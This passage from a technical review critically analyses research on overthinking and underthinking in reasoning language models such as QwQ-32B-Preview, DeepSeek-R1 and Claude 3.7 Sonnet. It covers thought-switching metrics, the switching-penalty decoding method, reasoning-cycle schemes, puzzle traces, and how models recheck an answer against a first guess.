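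The same ambiguity affects a later study, *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to divide the traces and then counted the thoughts shorter than a chosen length $L$. With $L$ set at 100 tokens, the count rose with difficulty on MATH500 and was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. It is reassuring that the pattern also appears with a different segmenter. But the measure is a total, so a response three times as long would have about three times as many short thoughts even if the model reasoned the same way. A short thought is also not necessarily a good one abandoned, since a competent solver can see in a few lines that an approach is hopeless and leave it.

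### How much more often wrong responses switch

The paper's most quoted result is that wrong responses contained on average 225% more tokens and 418% more thought switches than correct ones. The increase in thought switches partly reflects the greater length of the wrong responses.

Wrong responses contain 225% more tokens than right ones, or 3.25 times as many, and 418% more thought switches, or 5.18 times as many. They therefore switch about 1.6 times as often per token (5.18 / 3.25), which is a real difference but much smaller than the fivefold difference in total switches. Equivalently, their thoughts are a bit under two-thirds as long. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the two percentages as ratios of averages over the same responses.

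Even the factor of 1.6 could arise without the model abandoning any approach too soon. Suppose that a failed approach always takes 300 tokens and a successful one takes 900. A right response with two failed approaches and one successful one has three thoughts and 1,500 tokens. The model can stop there because it has found the answer. If it doesn't find the answer, it keeps trying, and a wrong response with 15 failed approaches has 15 thoughts and 4,500 tokens. The wrong response then has three times the tokens, five times the thoughts and about 1.7 times as many thoughts per token. These ratios come from invented numbers but are close to the reported ones, even though every approach the model abandoned in this example would have failed.

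The comparison also mixes problems of different difficulty. Wrong responses come mostly from harder problems, where thought counts are higher anyway. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem would remove that effect. Wang and colleagues come close to this when they test laconic decoding, which runs the model several times on one problem and keeps the shortest response. With four runs per problem on AIME 2024, it raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy from 38.4% to 47.0% and R1's from 73.9% to 81.4%. Shorter responses to the same problem are therefore more likely to be right, so difficulty can't fully explain the extra length of wrong responses. But this result is about length rather than switching, and it fits the keeps-going explanation just as well.

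### Testing whether an abandoned thought was correct

To tell whether a model had dropped good ideas or was simply confused, Wang and colleagues had two language models assess each thought. The assessors were versions of Llama (70 billion parameters) and Qwen (32 billion) that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Each assessor receives the problem, the correct answer and the text of one thought. It checks the thought, works it through to the end if the thought seems able to lead to the correct answer, and gives a confidence score out of 2. A thought counts as correct if either assessor gives it a 2.

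By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. In more than half of the wrong responses, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. Correct thoughts were concentrated near the start, often among the first few. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often start with a correct approach and then switch away from it.

Underthinking means that the model left a thought which it would have carried to the right answer, but the assessor judges whether some solver could get there. The assessor is also given the answer, which makes it much easier to tell where a vague beginning is heading. The 32-billion-parameter assessor scores 61.4% on AIME 2024, against 38.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview, so it may be able to finish a start that QwQ-32B-Preview could not. Since it also has the problem, it might simply solve the problem itself and credit the draft. An obvious control would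 be to give it an empty or irrelevant draft and see how often it still awards a 2, but the paper reports no such test.

The paper reports a test of the assessors' accuracy. Wang and colleagues took the last thought from each of QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to 90 AIME problems and labelled it correct if the response was correct. They shortened the correct thoughts so that both groups averaged about 278 tokens, because the assessors might otherwise have told them apart by length alone. The assessors recognised 29 of the 35 correct thoughts (82.9%) and rejected 45 of the 55 incorrect ones (81.8%).

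### What the assessor's errors could produce

The main claim has the form "at least one thought in this response is correct", so the assessor's errors on individual thoughts add up, even at 82% accuracy. The assessor judged 10 of the 55 incorrect thoughts, or 18%, to be correct. If a response contains ten thoughts, all incorrect, and the assessor judges each one independently, the chance that it rejects all ten is $0.818^{10}$, or about 13%. In the other 87% of such responses, it would wrongly report at least one correct thought.

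The observed figure was over 70%. Assessor error alone would produce 70% if each response contained six bad thoughts, and wrong responses to hard problems often contain more than six. Assessor error could also explain the other finding. If the assessor passes 18% of bad thoughts, then among responses with ten thoughts, all bad, 57% would be expected to have more than 10% of their thoughts pass. So neither figure by itself shows that the models had correct thoughts to abandon.

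The 87% figure may be too pessimistic. The errors are surely not independent, because all the thoughts in a response concern the same problem. If a problem is easy for the assessor once it has the answer, it may pass most of the thoughts, while on another problem it may pass none. When errors cluster like this, fewer responses contain at least one false pass. The 18% may also be too high. A final thought that ended in a wrong answer could have been a sound approach with an arithmetic slip, in which case the assessor was right to pass it and the label was wrong. However, with only 55 examples, the rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Even at 10%, ten bad thoughts would still yield at least one "correct" thought in 65% of responses.

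The better reply is that the thoughts judged correct cluster early in the responses, which random error doesn't explain. An assessor with a constant error rate would pass bad thoughts equally often at every position. Peng and colleagues likewise report that correct thoughts tend to appear early in Qwen3-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A constant error rate would also give similar shares of passes for all models, but Wang and colleagues found fewer correct thoughts in the wrong responses of the more advanced models.

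But an error rate that changes with position could explain the clustering. The opening of a response usually restates the problem and sets up the obvious equations, so it contains little that could be wrong, and an assessor with the answer can complete the solution from there. Later thoughts contain more specific and sometimes odd ideas, which are easier to reject. Since Wang and colleagues measured the error rate only on final thoughts, their test doesn't show how often the assessor wrongly passes an opening. The data for later positions also come from fewer and longer responses, presumably to the problems the model understood least.

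The early clustering makes it likely that some wrong responses contain a good start that the model abandoned. The 70% figure is best treated as a loose upper estimate of how many do. A more direct test is to make the model continue the abandoned thought and see whether it reaches the correct answer. Other researchers began doing this in September 2025.

### The underthinking score

The score turns the judgement about correct thoughts into a number. For the $N$ wrong responses to a test set,

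$$\xi_{UT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T_i-\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the $i$-th wrong response and $\hat{T}_i$ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $\hat{T}_i$ equals $T_i$ and the response contributes zero. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because a model that never had a good idea lacks understanding and did not underthink.

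The problem in the 25-thought example involves two expressions that resemble ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). QwQ-32B-Preview recognises this in its first thought and considers setting the expressions equal, which is a valid approach. After 411 tokens it switches to other thoughts, and the remaining 7,270 tokens don't lead to the answer. The score is $1 - 411/7681$, or 0.946.

The score measures how much text follows the first good idea in a failed response. Despite the paper's title, it does not count thought switches. QwQ-32B-Preview would also have scored 0.946 if it had switched only once, from its first thought to a wrong approach that it followed for 7,270 tokens. The score is similar to outcome efficiency but covers only failed responses, so readers can consider it alongside accuracy without counting the same errors twice.

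The table gives the results as percentages. The number of wrong responses follows from the accuracies and the sizes of the test sets. MATH500-Hard consists of the 134 level 5 problems in MATH500. R1-Preview has no GPQA result because its web interface allowed only 50 messages a day.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Wrong responses | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500-Hard | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 21 | 58.2 |
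| MATH500-Hard | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 83.6% | 22 | 61.5 |
| MATH500-Hard | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 10 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 80 | 48.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 53 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 8 | 37.0 |

R1 is the most accurate model on all three test sets. It has the highest underthinking score on MATH500-Hard and GPQA Diamond, but by far the lowest on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may write longer but less effective reasoning when it is uncertain. They also suggest that R1 may be better suited to AIME problems, so that its reasoning stays focused there even when its answer is wrong.

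The counts in the fourth column suggest that R1's apparent advantage comes largely from small samples. R1's 65.4 is an average over ten responses and its 37.0 an average over eight, so two or three responses could move either figure by 20 points. Data from a later experiment in the paper support this. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each problem and reported a weighted score, which counts correct responses as zero. Dividing that score by the share of wrong responses gives the average over wrong responses alone. For R1 on AIME 2024 that is 14.6 divided by 26.2%, or about 56, and for QwQ-32B-Preview it is 40.6 divided by 61.7%, or about 66. With 32 times as much data, most of R1's apparent advantage disappears.

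Scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model is scored only on the problems it failed, and these differ from model to model. R1's ten failures on MATH500-Hard are likely to be among the hardest problems in the set, while QwQ-32B-Preview's 21 must include some easier ones.

The assessor's errors also inflate the score. One false pass early in a response can make nearly all of the remaining text count as underthinking. If a response again has ten bad thoughts of equal length, and the assessor passes each with a probability of 18%, the response should score 0 but would score 52 on average. With 20 bad thoughts, it would score 73. The scores in the table run from 37 to 76, so they lie mostly within the range that error alone could produce. As with the 70%, the inflation would be smaller if the errors bunch together. Even so, a score of 58 can't be taken to mean that 58%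 of the text in failed responses came after a good idea.

### The thought switching penalty

If models fail because they switch too early, making them switch less should raise their accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called TIP (thought switching penalty), which changes how the model picks its next token and requires no further training.

At each position $t$, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_{t,v}$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The penalty lowers the logits of a set $\hat{V}$ of tokens that tend to open a new thought, such as "alternatively":

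$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v}-\alpha & \text{if } v\in\hat{V} \text{ and } t<\Psi+\beta\\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\Psi$ is the position where the current thought began, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ is the number of tokens for which it lasts. After $\beta$ tokens on one thought, the model can switch as it normally would. Each switch starts a new thought and a new penalty.

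Wang and colleagues tried five penalty strengths from 3 to 30 and five durations from 300 to 700 tokens on the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. The best setting was the weakest penalty, $\alpha = 3$, for 600 tokens. Subtracting 3 from a logit divides the token's odds by about 20. This reduces a 50% probability of writing "alternatively" to about 5%, but a 90% probability only to 31%. So the chosen penalty prevents most switches that had a low or moderate probability but still allows many that were almost certain.

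The search also showed that penalizing switches for longer can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the penalty's strength. At $\alpha = 3$, lengthening the penalty from 300 to 600 tokens raised accuracy from 35.2% to 39.8%. At $\alpha = 20$, which in practice forbids the penalized words, extending it beyond 300 tokens lowered accuracy, evidently because some switches help.

The next table shows results with that one setting, averaged over 32 responses per problem. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

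| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Switching tokens per response | Average interval between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500-Hard | QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 | 446 → 518 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 | 357 → 433 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 | 460 → 516 |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 | 820 → 1,018 |
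| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 | 580 → 942 |

Accuracy rose in all five rows, including those for two models on which the researchers had not tuned the penalty. The gain for QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME 2024 is too large to be sampling noise, but R1's one-point gain could be. With 30 problems and 32 responses to each, chance could move the difference by a point or two.

QwQ-32B-Preview's gain on AIME 2024 was even larger when it had several tries. With the penalty, the chance that at least one of 16 responses to a problem is correct rose from 62.7% to 74.0%. The penalty therefore helped the model solve problems it had almost never solved before, as well as making it more reliable on those it sometimes solved. This is what one would expect if the model had been starting correctly on the newly solved problems but not continuing. R1's rate stayed at 89.8%.

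The penalty also improved results when combined with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several responses. With four responses per problem, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 43.7% on AIME 2024 with voting alone and 51.4% with voting and the penalty.

A simpler alternative is to ask the model to persist. Wang and colleagues prompted R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.4%. Switching tokens fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 per response, and the interval between them shrank from 580 to 520 tokens. They conclude that switching is a generation habit that instructions barely change. However, the prompt also told R1 to be concise, keep responses brief and solve each problem in a single thought process. These instructions could have led R1 to cut its ideas short, so the prompt was not a clean test.

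### What the gains show about cause

Penalising a set of switching words made the model more accurate, at least for QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME. This experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of the model's right and wrong responses. The model and problems were the same with and without the penalty, so neither ability nor difficulty can explain the gain.

It is harder to show that accuracy rose *because* the model stopped abandoning good thoughts. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching, the opposite of what one would expect if that were the mechanism. QwQ-32B-Preview gained 5.8 points on AIME 2024 with only 14% fewer switching tokens. On GPQA Diamond, it used 65% fewer and gained 1.5 points, while R1 used 59% fewer on AIME 2024 and gained one point. Test sets differ in how much room they leave for improvement, but QwQ-32B-Preview still fails about two-fifths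 of GPQA Diamond. The few switches that the penalty prevented on AIME may have been the harmful ones, but the data don't show this.

The underthinking score is also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the weighted score in every case, for example from 40.6 to 35.8 for QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME 2024. But the weighted score counts correct responses as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises, whatever the reason. Dividing by the share of wrong responses again removes this effect, and wrong responses then show nearly as much underthinking with the penalty as without it. Their average score goes from about 66 to 64 for QwQ-32B-Preview. R1's drops the most, from 56 to 52, and the other three fall by about two points.

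If 70% of wrong responses contained a thought that the model could have finished, always persisting with the right thought could rescue up to 70% of them. The penalty rescued far fewer. QwQ-32B-Preview's error rate on AIME 2024 fell from 61.7% to 55.9%, so about 9% of its errors disappeared. In the other four rows, the figure is between 3% and 7%. This doesn't refute the 70% figure, because the penalty can't tell a promising thought from a hopeless one and prolongs both. Zhang and colleagues make this objection in *SmartSwitch*, where they argue that suppressing thought-switching words across the board may block exploration that the model needs. Total accuracy doesn't show whether the net effect was small because the penalty rescued many responses and spoiled nearly as many others, or because there were few to rescue.

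The general benefit looks even smaller in outside tests by Peng and colleagues, who applied the penalty to four newer or smaller models as a baseline for their own method. On AIME 2024, it raised accuracy from 27.5% to 30.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, from 60.4% to 62.5% for a 14-billion-parameter one, and from 67.1% to 67.5% for Qwen3-32B. It lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 58.3% for Qwen3-8B. With eight runs per problem, differences of up to about four points could be noise, so none of the four results is a clear gain or loss.

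Their averages over four test sets are more favourable to the penalty, with gains between 0.05 and 1.75 points. But the largest gain, for Qwen3-8B, depends on a jump from 71.8% to 81.1% on a set of programming problems. Three quite different methods in the same comparison produced similar jumps on that set, so the baseline run may have been unusually poor. On the three mathematics sets alone, the penalty lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by just under a point. The average response length changed by only about 1% in either direction for all four models, so whatever the models wrote in place of the penalised switches was about as long.

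## April to June 2025: repeated cycles and the position of correct answers in a trace

Marjanović and colleagues tried to describe the whole course of a trace. Their scheme includes the approaches that a model abandons, which a count of complete solutions leaves out, and the answers that it repeats within one approach, which a count of thoughts leaves out.

### The cycle scheme

Since R1's line breaks are unreliable boundaries, Marjanović and colleagues read traces by hand, looked for recurring patterns and settled on four stages:

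1. Problem definition: R1 restates the problem, usually ending with a sentence such as "I need to find ...".
2. Bloom cycle: R1 breaks the problem into subproblems and works through them to an interim answer.
3. Reconstruction cycles: R1 reconsiders something from the bloom, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". A cycle may or may not end in a new interim answer, and there can be any number of them.
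4. Final decision: R1 writes that it is confident and gives its answer.

A reconstruction cycle doesn't have to contain an answer, so it is a looser unit than a solution. Under this scheme, the robe trace has a bloom, three reconstruction cycles and a final decision. The closing restatement, which made it uncertain how many solutions the trace contains, is part of the final decision.

To apply the scheme more widely, Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o label 400 R1 traces, using their rules and some human-annotated examples. The traces came from four tasks, with 100 from each: solving mathematics problems, answering questions from a supplied passage that might be wrong or irrelevant, interpreting grammatically confusing sentences, and responding to harmful questions. The researchers inspected the labels by hand, which is more human checking than either founding study reports. However, they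 don't report how often they disagreed with GPT-4o, and the scheme they checked against was their own.

Problem definition and the final decision took up about the same amount of text in all four tasks. The tasks differed mainly in how long R1 spent on reconstruction cycles.

The bloom is usually the longest cycle, and later cycles tend to get shorter. In the averages for mathematics, roughly every fifth reconstruction is also longer. Marjanović and colleagues caution that individual traces don't follow this pattern. Long cycles are most common right after the bloom and then recur at irregular intervals. The averages for late cycles also include only the traces that reach those cycles, so a few unusual traces could produce a peak.

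After reading the long and short cycles, they distinguished three kinds. In a re-bloom, R1 breaks the problem down in a new way and follows that approach to its end, which makes the cycle long. In rumination, it returns to a breakdown it has already examined. In abandonment, it starts on a new breakdown and drops it. Rumination is typical of overthinking and abandonment might be underthinking, but both produce short cycles, so length can't separate them.

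### A worked example: the seating problem

One MATH500 problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same. R1's first answer is 720, which is correct. Marjanović and colleagues print excerpts from the reasoning that comes after it.

| Cycle | Opening word | What R1 does | Answer | Their label |
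|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | | Treats the three friends as one block: 120 × 6 | 720 | Bloom |
| 2 | "Alternatively" | Fixes Pierre's seat: 2 × 5! | 240 | Re-bloom |
| 13 | "Wait" | Tries fixing different people's seats: 2! × 5! | 240 | Rumination |
| 18 | "Alternatively" | Starts on a formula with (n − 1)!/n and drops it | None | Abandonment |
| 20 | "Wait" | Fixes Pierre's seat again: 2 × 2 × 120 | 480 | Re-bloom |

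The first method is correct. The block of three friends and the other five people make six units, which can go around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, giving 720 seatings. Fixing Pierre's seat also works, but 2 × 5! = 240 counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. There are another 240 with him at the left end and 240 with him at the right end, so the total is again 720. Completing the second method would have confirmed R1's first answer. The printed excerpt omits the step that would explain the extra factor of 2 in cycle 20.

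This trace contains redundant checking (cycle 13) and an abandoned approach (cycle 18). It also contains new approaches that lead to wrong answers, which fit neither description. R1 has two answers after cycle 2, and which one is correct is still unresolved in cycle 13. Marjanović and colleagues compare such cycles to self-consistency, but self-consistency's majority vote works best when the samples are diverse, and R1 often repeats itself. They add that it is unclear how R1 settles on a final answer when its cycles produce different ones.

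The excerpts stop before the final answer, which determines whether the original metrics would indicate overthinking or underthinking. If R1 ended with 720, the trace would have a low outcome efficiency, a sign of overthinking. If it ended with 240, the response would be wrong despite a correct first thought, and its underthinking score would be high. In that case, R1 would have rejected the result of a completed thought, rather than leaving the thought too early. A high underthinking score can therefore come from excessive checking as well as from abandoned ideas.

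The example also shows how much the labels depend on judgement. Cycle 20 fixes Pierre's seat, as cycle 2 did, so one could call it rumination even though it produced a new number. Marker words don't determine the label, because "Alternatively" opens both a re-bloom and an abandoned approach, and "Wait" opens both a rumination and a re-bloom.

In another trace, R1 lost a correct answer while checking it. Multiplying 420,107,355 by 931,062,128, it reached the right product, 391,146,047,934,751,440. It then doubted how it had aligned two partial results, and eventually ran their digits together into a number about a thousand times too large. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that very long traces tend to fail either because R1 loses a correct answer in this way or because it starts down a wrong path and never recovers. They sampled 50 traces for each AIME 2024 problem and sorted them by length.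 On several problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the fall, because the traces being compared are for the same problem.

### Measuring rumination

Marjanović and colleagues measure rumination from the wording of the whole trace, without using the cycle boundaries. Their first measure is the share of five-word sequences that are repeats. The second is lexical diversity, for which they use the entropy of the words, normalised by the length of the trace. Written in terms of word counts, it is

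$$D = 1-\frac{\sum_{w} c(w)\log_2 c(w)}{N\log_2 N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the trace, $c(w)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs, and the sum runs over the distinct words. The value is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats only one word.

R1 repeated more five-word sequences and used a less diverse vocabulary on harder mathematics problems. By these measures, rumination increases with difficulty, as does the number of thoughts, but not the number of solutions.

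But harder problems also produce longer traces, and length affects both measures. A longer text will repeat more phrases even if it never returns to an earlier idea. Normalising by length doesn't fully correct for this. A 1,000-word trace that uses 250 different words equally often has a diversity of 0.80, while a trace eight times as long with four times the vocabulary, also used equally often, scores 0.77. Marjanović and colleagues report that rumination doesn't follow trace length across their four tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tasks also differ in subject and vocabulary. Comparing passages of equal length from easy and hard problems would be a better test.

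The measures also capture repeated wording, which isn't quite rumination in the paper's sense. A careful derivation may repeat "the number of ways to" a dozen times, while a recheck in different words would barely affect the measures. The paper's tentative finding that traces with more repetition are more often wrong also calls for caution, since wrong traces are longer too.

A later version of the paper examines two newer models on MATH500. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B goes through the same stages as R1, and its cycles also generally get shorter, but its bloom is longer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes much shorter traces without the reconstruction cycles. The scheme therefore describes how some models reason, and counting cycles would be of little use for studying gpt-oss.

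### Where correct solutions appear in puzzle traces

The seating trace is a single case of the right answer coming first. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for a general pattern by using puzzles, because a program can check every proposed solution exactly. They used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
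- Checker Jumping: swap two rows of checkers along a line that has one empty space.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The experimenters can make each puzzle harder by adding pieces. Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so 4 disks need 15 and 8 disks need 255.

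The trace analysis covers one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on. The prompt told the model to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explored a solution. A text-matching program extracted these lists and recorded how far through the trace each one appeared, and a simulator played them move by move. Unlike both founding studies, this method doesn't rely on a second language model to find the boundaries or judge correctness. But the instruction may change the reasoning, since a model that doesn't have to write out every list might explore more briefly.

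The position of correct solutions in a trace depended on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found correct ones mostly late in the trace. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often fixated on an early wrong one. For Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the share of solutions that were correct fell or fluctuated over the trace. It rose slightly with five to seven disks and stayed near zero with eight or more.

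However, the easy-puzzle result partly reflects how Shojaee and colleagues counted solutions. When the same list of moves appeared more than once in a trace, they kept only the first. One trace they print, for Tower of Hanoi with two disks, gives the correct solution and then repeats it six times. The analysis would count one correct solution near the beginning and nothing later. If Claude had also tried one wrong solution near the end, the trace would seem to move from right to wrong, even though almost all its solutions were correct. Removing duplicates shifts the counted correct solutions towards the start. The solutions counted later are new ones, which are more likely to be wrong when the puzzle is easy and the model has already solved it.

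So this analysis measures a different kind of overthinking from the one Chen and colleagues counted. It can detect a model trying wrong alternatives after a right answer, but not repeated confirmation, which seems to be the main fault in the two-disk trace. The result for moderately hard puzzles is more reliable, because keeping only the first copy of a correct solution makes correct solutions look earlier and so can't explain why they appeared late.

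This late arrival does not necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that correct thoughts cluster near the start of a response. They looked only at failed responses and counted a thought as correct if an assessor could complete it, whereas Shojaee and colleagues counted finished solutions. A model could begin with a promising idea and still take most of the trace to turn it into a valid list of moves. On the hardest puzzles, the fault seems to differ from underthinking, since a model that fixates on a wrong solution switches too little. Here too, because duplicates were removed, the data look the same whether Claude kept repeating the wrong solution or stopped proposing solutions.

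*The Illusion of Thinking* drew many objections, most of them to its broader claims about the limits of reasoning models. Two bear on the trace analysis, and both concern the harder puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that automatic scoring can miss abilities a model has, and recommends accepting solutions in more than one form. The extraction program would find no solution in a trace that describes a correct method without listing all 255 moves for eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the failures are real errors, since the first wrong move with eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50, well within the length limit. This answers the objection for the move lists Claude wrote out, but not for any solutions it described without listing the moves.

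The comment's other objection is that some of the puzzles were impossible. If a puzzle has no solution, we can't learn anything about the model from the absence of correct solutions in its trace. Shojaee and colleagues responded by limiting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, because six or more pairs need a boat that holds four people and theirs held three. Neither objection affects the results for easy and moderate puzzles, and the version they published at NeurIPS in 2025 keeps the same three-part pattern.

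One printed trace contains an abandoned approach that would definitely have worked, which the position data can't show. The puzzle is River Crossing with two pairs. Claude considers sending actor 2 and agent 2 across and bringing agent 2 back. It then rejects this because actor 1 would be with agent 2 "without A1", although agent 1 is standing on the same bank. The prompt's sample solution for two pairs begins with the same two moves. Claude rejects two other valid openings for similar reasons, and its final answer contains a real violation that it doesn't detect. No language model is needed here to judge whether the abandoned approach was promising. The trace also suggests that a faulty check can cause a model to abandon an approach, which a count of switches would miss.

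### Checking an answer against a first guess

A model may also check a correct answer repeatedly because that answer conflicts with what it would have guessed without reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *The First Impression Problem* and illustrate it with R1 counting the letter r in "strawberry". R1 spells out the word and counts three. It then writes "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and recounts several times, with the same result. When the researchers made R1 answer without reasoning, it guessed two.

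To measure such guesses, they insert a sentence into the trace stating that the model will answer without thinking further, close the trace and record the answer. They do this 64 times per question with varied wording. They then calculate the guesses' deviation from the answer the model gives after normal reasoning, which is the average absolute difference for numerical answers and the share of guesses that differ for multiple-choice questions. In the normal traces, they locate the first answer and count marker words such as "wait" as a rough measure of rechecking. This requires dividing each trace only once, after the first answer.

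Dang and colleagues tested R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on letter counting, a set of logic questions called KnowLogic, and AIME. They split each task's questions into low-deviation and high-deviation halves. R1 averaged 557 tokens on low-deviation letter-counting questions and 736 on high-deviation ones. Its averages were 2,966 and 4,214 on KnowLogic, and 7,935 and 9,764 on AIME 2024. Across the three models and these tasks, responses in the high-deviation half were between 21% and 43% longer.

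This might mean only that harder questions lead to both worse guesses and longer reasoning. Dang and colleagues respond that the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whatever the deviation, and that the extra length came afterwards. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but a model can reach an answer quickly and still be uncertain about it. If so, its guesses will vary more and it will check more, without the guesses causing the checks. The AIME result is even weaker evidence because the models almost never guessed an AIME answer correctly, so the deviation there may depend largely on the size of the correct answer.

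They therefore carried out two interventions on the 14-billion-parameter model. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, then let it continue. They reasoned that the question prompts the guess, so removing it should weaken the guess's influence.

| Task | Tokens to first answer | Total tokens, before → after | Cut in text after first answer | Accuracy, before → after |
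|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (English) | 259 | 541 → 453 | 31% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Letter counting (Chinese) | 245 | 1,082 → 783 | 36% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| KnowLogic | 4,922 | 6,321 → 5,858 | 33% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 → 7,706 | 54% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 → 10,303 | 34% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

The model's later text shrank by about a third or more on every task, with little or no loss of accuracy. The accuracy gains on AIME amount to one problem out of 30 in 2024 and three in 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute the gains on the harder tasks largely to responses that had previously got stuck repeating the same text. The table also shows that the model wrote more than half of its AIME text after its first answer. By contrast, on the AIME problems it solved, QwQ-32B-Preview used most of its tokens before reaching the correct answer. But the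 models differ, and Dang and colleagues count the first answer whether right or wrong, so some of the later text may be correcting a wrong answer.

Deleting the question removes the conditions of the problem as well as the guess, so the model may check less simply because it has less to check against. The comparison between low and high deviation is more informative. On the Chinese letter-counting questions, deletion reduced the gap between the two halves from 31.5% to 15.2%. Assuming the first answer came at the same point in both halves, deletion cut the text after that answer by about 30% where the model's guesses were close and about 40% where they were far off. This difference is what the explanation predicts, but it is much smaller than the overall effect of deletion.

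The second intervention changes the model's guess but not the question. Dang and colleagues took 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses were close to its reasoned answer, and trained the model on false statements of the answers, with 50 rewordings of each. For another 500 questions, on which the guesses were far off, they trained it on true statements. For comparison, they trained other copies on false or true statements about different questions. With the false statements, the average response grew from 355 tokens to 455, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%. With the true statements, the average response shrank from 601 tokens to 412, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 76.6%.

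This is the best evidence in the study that a conflicting guess causes rechecking, because the comparison groups had the same kind of training and answered the same questions. However, it comes from one model and one very simple task. In letter counting, a single memorised fact can be the whole answer. A guess is unlikely to have as much influence on an AIME problem, where the model has little basis for making one.

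Dang and colleagues also examined attention, which determines how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. When the model was about to write a word such as "wait", it attended to the question more than four times as strongly as at other points. They take this as a sign that the question reactivates the guess. The attention data fit this explanation but don't add much support for it, because a model that was properly checking its answer against the question would show the same pattern.

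Finally, Dang and colleagues applied Chen and colleagues' training method, which cuts examples after the first correct solution and one reflection, to the Chinese letter-counting task. The training roughly halved the length of responses, but those in the high-deviation half were still 27% longer than the rest, compared with 31.5% before. They conclude that such training shortens traces only superficially and leaves the influence of the guess in place. However, the gap fell from 294 tokens to 121, so the training removed most of the extra text associated with a conflicting guess. After training, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 63.3% to 50.0%, or from 19 correct answers to 15.

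## October 2025: whether later attempts change the first answer

Dang and colleagues tried to explain why a model keeps checking after it has an answer. In October 2025, another group of researchers studied how often this checking changes the answer. Chen and colleagues had found that the first solution was correct in more than 92% of responses that contained a correct one, but that figure doesn't measure whether the answer changed afterwards. The new group therefore tracked every answer in the trace.

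### Finding the candidate answers

The researchers numbered the lines of each trace and had a language model list every line that presents an answer to the whole problem, called a candidate answer. The text between consecutive candidate answers is called a reflection, and the text before the first is called forward reasoning.

The extracting model writes only line numbers and answers, so it can't miscopy the trace. Its prompt tells it not to judge whether an answer is correct. It may carry out one trivial step. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of a number and a line gives the number as 123456, it records 456. It must leave out intermediate results and anything that needs real further work.

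Under these rules, the robe trace has at least five candidate answers and four reflections. This count includes the closing restatement, because the prompt covers every explicit presentation of an answer, even a repeated one, but leaves out the text after the closing marker, because the extractor receives only the trace. The same rules produce two candidates when a model states an answer and restates it on the next line, even though the "reflection" between them contains no checking. Such restatements raise the share of reflections that leave the answer unchanged.

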